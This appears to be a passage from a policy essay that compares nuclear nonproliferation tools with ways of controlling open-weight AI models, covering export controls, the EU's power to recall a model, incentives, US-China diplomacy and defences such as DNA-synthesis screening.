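Under two exceptions to the regulation, some published encryption software stays controlled, and so do files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Regulators could add a third exception for the weights of very capable models. This would let the government stop an American company from publishing a model that was still private, but it would not retrieve copies of weights already published.

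The U.S. government has come closest to controlling weights with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which covered certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, including some trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption had a reason, since controlling a model does little good when anybody can download a better one. But each better open model would have released more closed models from control, so the developer most willing to publish would in effect have decided which closed models were controlled.

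In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, a year after Commerce had said it would not enforce it. Commerce has now removed the classification for weights, but private weights are still subject to some control. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that American products on no control list remain subject to restrictions on particular users and uses.

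Cremean also explains why agencies have done so little about AI software. The export statute requires them to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. A control on publishing weights would be especially hard to justify on the first consideration, because most of the capable open models are already Chinese.

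A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

Export controls can cover model weights that a developer keeps private, much as they cover nuclear designs, and a new law might cover the decision to publish. Control ends at publication partly because current rules stop there, but extending them would add little control, since someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

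### Accounting, interdiction, sabotage and dismantling

Nuclear material accounting has no counterpart for published models, because nobody knows how many copies exist. Hosting companies can count their customers, but this leaves out attackers who use private copies.

Interdiction cannot stop published weights from spreading. A government can block a download page, but one person who gets around the block can pass the file to others on a portable drive. Police and customs officers can still intercept other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials or money.

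Sabotage is only partly useful against published models, because it can at most disrupt a known group for a while. The Stuxnet computer worm set back Iran's nuclear program around 2010 by damaging centrifuges that took time to replace. A group that loses its computers to a cyberattack, however, can download a published model again once it has new ones. Someone could also upload corrupted copies of a model in the hope that attackers would use them, but careful users can detect these by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the original's.

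Dismantling a nuclear program has no counterpart once weights are public, because even someone who honestly deletes every copy they hold can download the model again. If police break up a criminal group that uses the model, other groups can still get it.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act's *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes this request as the last of three steps, after demanding documents and evaluating the model, and says the powers apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, its AI Office can negotiate with the provider, and the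 Commission can make the provider's promises binding.

The law defines recall for AI systems, which are products built around one or more models, but not for models themselves. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a recall is a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or to take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applied to a model, a provider might comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies stayed where they were.

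A company that publishes weights for free is still subject to the law. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available on the market includes supplying it for free, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. That would cover a company such as Moonshot, but probably not a hobbyist who uploads another copy. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so its effect on everyone else depends on what the provider can make them do.

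| Where the model is | What an order to the provider could achieve |
|---|---|
| The provider's own servers and download page | The provider can remove it within hours |
| Companies that host it under an agreement with the provider | The provider may be able to end the agreement |
| Companies that host it under a permissive licence | Probably nothing, without their cooperation or another law |
| Other people's uploads to model-sharing sites | Nothing, unless the site agrees to remove them |
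| Private copies, in Europe or elsewhere | Nothing, unless the owners choose to delete them |

An order is therefore only a partial counterpart. It could still make a model inconvenient to find and use, which might deter opportunists without their own hardware, but it would not stop a capable attacker who had already downloaded the weights. A fine is also less of a threat to a company that does little business in Europe.

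A power to stop publication would be more useful, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission one for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has initial evidence that a provider has broken the AI Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also demand access to a model's weights to evaluate it.

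The Commission has to use this power before a model's weights are released. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 within eleven days of the model's first appearance, which would leave very little time for an evaluation. Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly short of resources, and cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even a successful order would apply only to the European market. If the company published elsewhere, Europeans could probably get a copy within the day.

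### Reducing the wish for a weapon

Many states that could build a bomb have not wanted one enough to accept the consequences. Demand-side tools are meant to keep it that way. The best-known is the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the states with weapons to pursue disarmament.

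| Tool | What it does in the nuclear case | Possible AI version | Who might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees | An ally's protection reduces the need for a bomb | Dependable access to hosted models, and help after an attack | Governments that want weights in case a supplier cuts them off |
| Treaty bargain | States give up the bomb and get civil technology | Access to models, chips and safety methods in return for limits on release | States and large developers |
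| Sanctions | They make a weapons programme expensive | Fines, or loss of chips and foreign markets | Developers and hosting companies with business abroad |
| Norms | They make building a bomb disreputable | Testing before release, and delay when the results are bad | Developers, model-sharing sites and researchers |

All four nonproliferation tools have only partial counterparts for open-weight AI, because those counterparts can influence states and developers before release but hardly ever anonymous users. Nobody can offer a security guarantee to a person they cannot identify, or threaten that person's export business. Criminal law may deter some users if they think the police will find them.

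A guarantee of access depends on the supplier keeping its promise, which foreign governments have had more reason to doubt since Washington's order of June 2026. A supplier could reassure them by placing servers in their territory, under a contract that makes a cut-off difficult. But giving the customer more control over those servers also makes it easier for someone there to copy the weights.

The treaty bargain has a similar problem. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without an enrichment plant, and in the same way it can use a hosted model without having the weights. But some benefits of AI depend on having the weights, including the freedom to modify a model and to keep data away from foreign companies. The bargain would appeal most to countries that mainly want a good service at a low price.

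Hedlin proposes a different incentive, in which the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that produce open models meeting set criteria for performance and safety. The United States would also share its methods for making open models safer with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Hedlin thinks a joint agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If only China had them, an American proposal to limit open models could look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry.

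The argument about comparable commitments is convincing, but the safer models would protect people mainly from careless users, because an attacker will choose whichever capable model is least restricted. Safer models would hinder attackers only if developers in both countries adopted the methods for every leading open model, and even then older models would still be available.

There are some signs of a norm among developers. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of hacking, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies may have been responding to the prospect of regulation as much as to other people's expectations. Norms against publication are also more fragile than the norm against nuclear weapons, because one developer that publishes a model gives it to everyone, whereas North Korea's bomb added only one nuclear state. If ten developers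 could publish a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten did.

Sanctions, too, can change only what a developer does next. According to Tech Policy Press, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Such measures might persuade a company to publish less, but its earlier models would remain in circulation.

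### Washington, Beijing and the dispute over release

The US government currently favours American open models. In August 2026, Tech Brew reported that a White House framework for reviewing advanced models covered only closed ones. Tech Brew suggested this was likely because users could remove an open model's safeguards after the review, and because leaving open models out might encourage American companies to build more of them. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI for the world to adopt. The Energy Department also has a programme to promote open models.

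Chinese companies already have most of that market. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to the earlier spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment: China gives the weights away, sells products and services around them, and benefits from the resulting dependence. Beijing's October draft export controls suggest that it also wants to be able to withhold its best models.

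The United States and China discussed AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

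An incident channel is closer to the Cold War hotline than to a nonproliferation agreement. If criminals attacked an American hospital with a Chinese open model, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it was not responsible and perhaps help identify the attackers, but neither government could switch the model off.

Advocates of open release have a strong argument against limits that apply in only one country. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a leading model from scratch, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed ones. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by Hall, objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge,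 told Hall that academics who study how models could be used for attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence.

The economic benefits of open-weight models are probably large, but nobody has measured them well. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about open-weight models, which may have different effects.

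Advocates of limits point out that nobody can correct a mistaken release. Arguello describes publication as directly transferring operational power to people nobody can then supervise. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish more capable models only with credible evidence that they could control the risks, and warn that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Limits need not mean a ban. Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

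A developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them, which is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear. But withholding can also have lasting effects. A country that builds its public services on a rival's models during the delay may find it expensive to switch, and an attacker may exploit a flaw that a defender with the weights would have found.

As with marginal risk, the dispute depends largely on whether others would publish a comparable model anyway. Stoica asks what the alternative to open release would be. The most plausible alternative is a limit that every capable developer accepts, but the September summit did not produce one.

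### Patching, screening and other controls on complements

Governments have few ways to protect a city from a nuclear explosion, which is one reason nonproliferation concentrates on stopping the bomb from spreading. But defenders can reduce many of the harms people fear from open models even after the models have spread. Such defences work whether an attacker uses a private copy, a stolen model or a hosted one, and nobody has to identify the attacker first. They can also help against attacks that involve no AI, and some biological defences can help against natural epidemics.

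Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) uses this point to argue for openness. It recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, similarly argues that the debate overstates the long-term importance of chip controls and neglects cloud services, identity checks, monitoring and security tools. These measures are promising for the many people who use a model through someone else's service, but they don't affect an attacker who runs their own copy on their own hardware.

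Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the model's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. This is good advice for a company trying to keep its own AI agent from doing damage, but an attacker who controls the whole system will give the agent every permission it needs. The protection therefore has to come from the victim's system.

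Controls on what people need besides model weights and chips to cause harm are the closest counterpart to nuclear supply controls. After bomb designs had spread, governments could still control the material and equipment needed to use them. Similarly, someone who wants to use an open model to cause a biological disaster still needs suitable materials, equipment and somewhere to work.

DNA-synthesis screening is one tool that still works once weights are public, because it doesn't depend on which model the customer used. Laboratories often order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

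Cooperation between the companies may matter as much as the quality of each one's checks. Suppose each company catches 95% of dangerous orders and its mistakes are independent of the others'. A buyer who tries ten companies has about a 40% chance of getting an order through. If the companies share their refusals and the first refusal stops the buyer from trying elsewhere, that chance falls to 5%. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell each other about exports they have refused.

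A buyer may also evade screening by finding a company that does not screen, splitting an order into harmless-looking pieces, or making the DNA on a machine in a private laboratory. More capable models may help people design sequences that have a dangerous function but don't resemble anything on the list. Companies would then have to predict what a sequence does, which is harder than comparing it with known sequences.

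Badly designed controls can also increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be doing this. The rules could, for example, make it harder for specialists of different nationalities to test a model together. Wider controls on laboratory equipment would affect thousands of hospitals and universities for every attacker they stopped.

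Hacking requires fewer things besides the model that can be controlled. An attacker needs hardware and a way into the target, and often gets in by buying a stolen password. Companies can make stolen passwords less useful by requiring a second proof of identity. Ransomware gangs also need a way to get paid, so governments can pressure the exchanges that convert their cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Pressuring exchanges would not stop spies or vandals, who don't need a ransom.

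The main argument against relying on these defences is that they are too slow, as the backlog of repairs after Claude Mythos suggests. An attacker needs to find only one weak point that defenders have left unprotected. A hospital may keep the same equipment for ten years while models improve every few months.

A large software company can use open models to find flaws before attackers do, as advocates of open release argue, but a small water utility may have nobody who can use them. Defences are most likely to keep up with attacks where one repair protects everyone, as an automatic browser update can. In biology, where protecting a population takes years, there is a stronger case for controlling materials and for holding back a model that would make them much easier to misuse.
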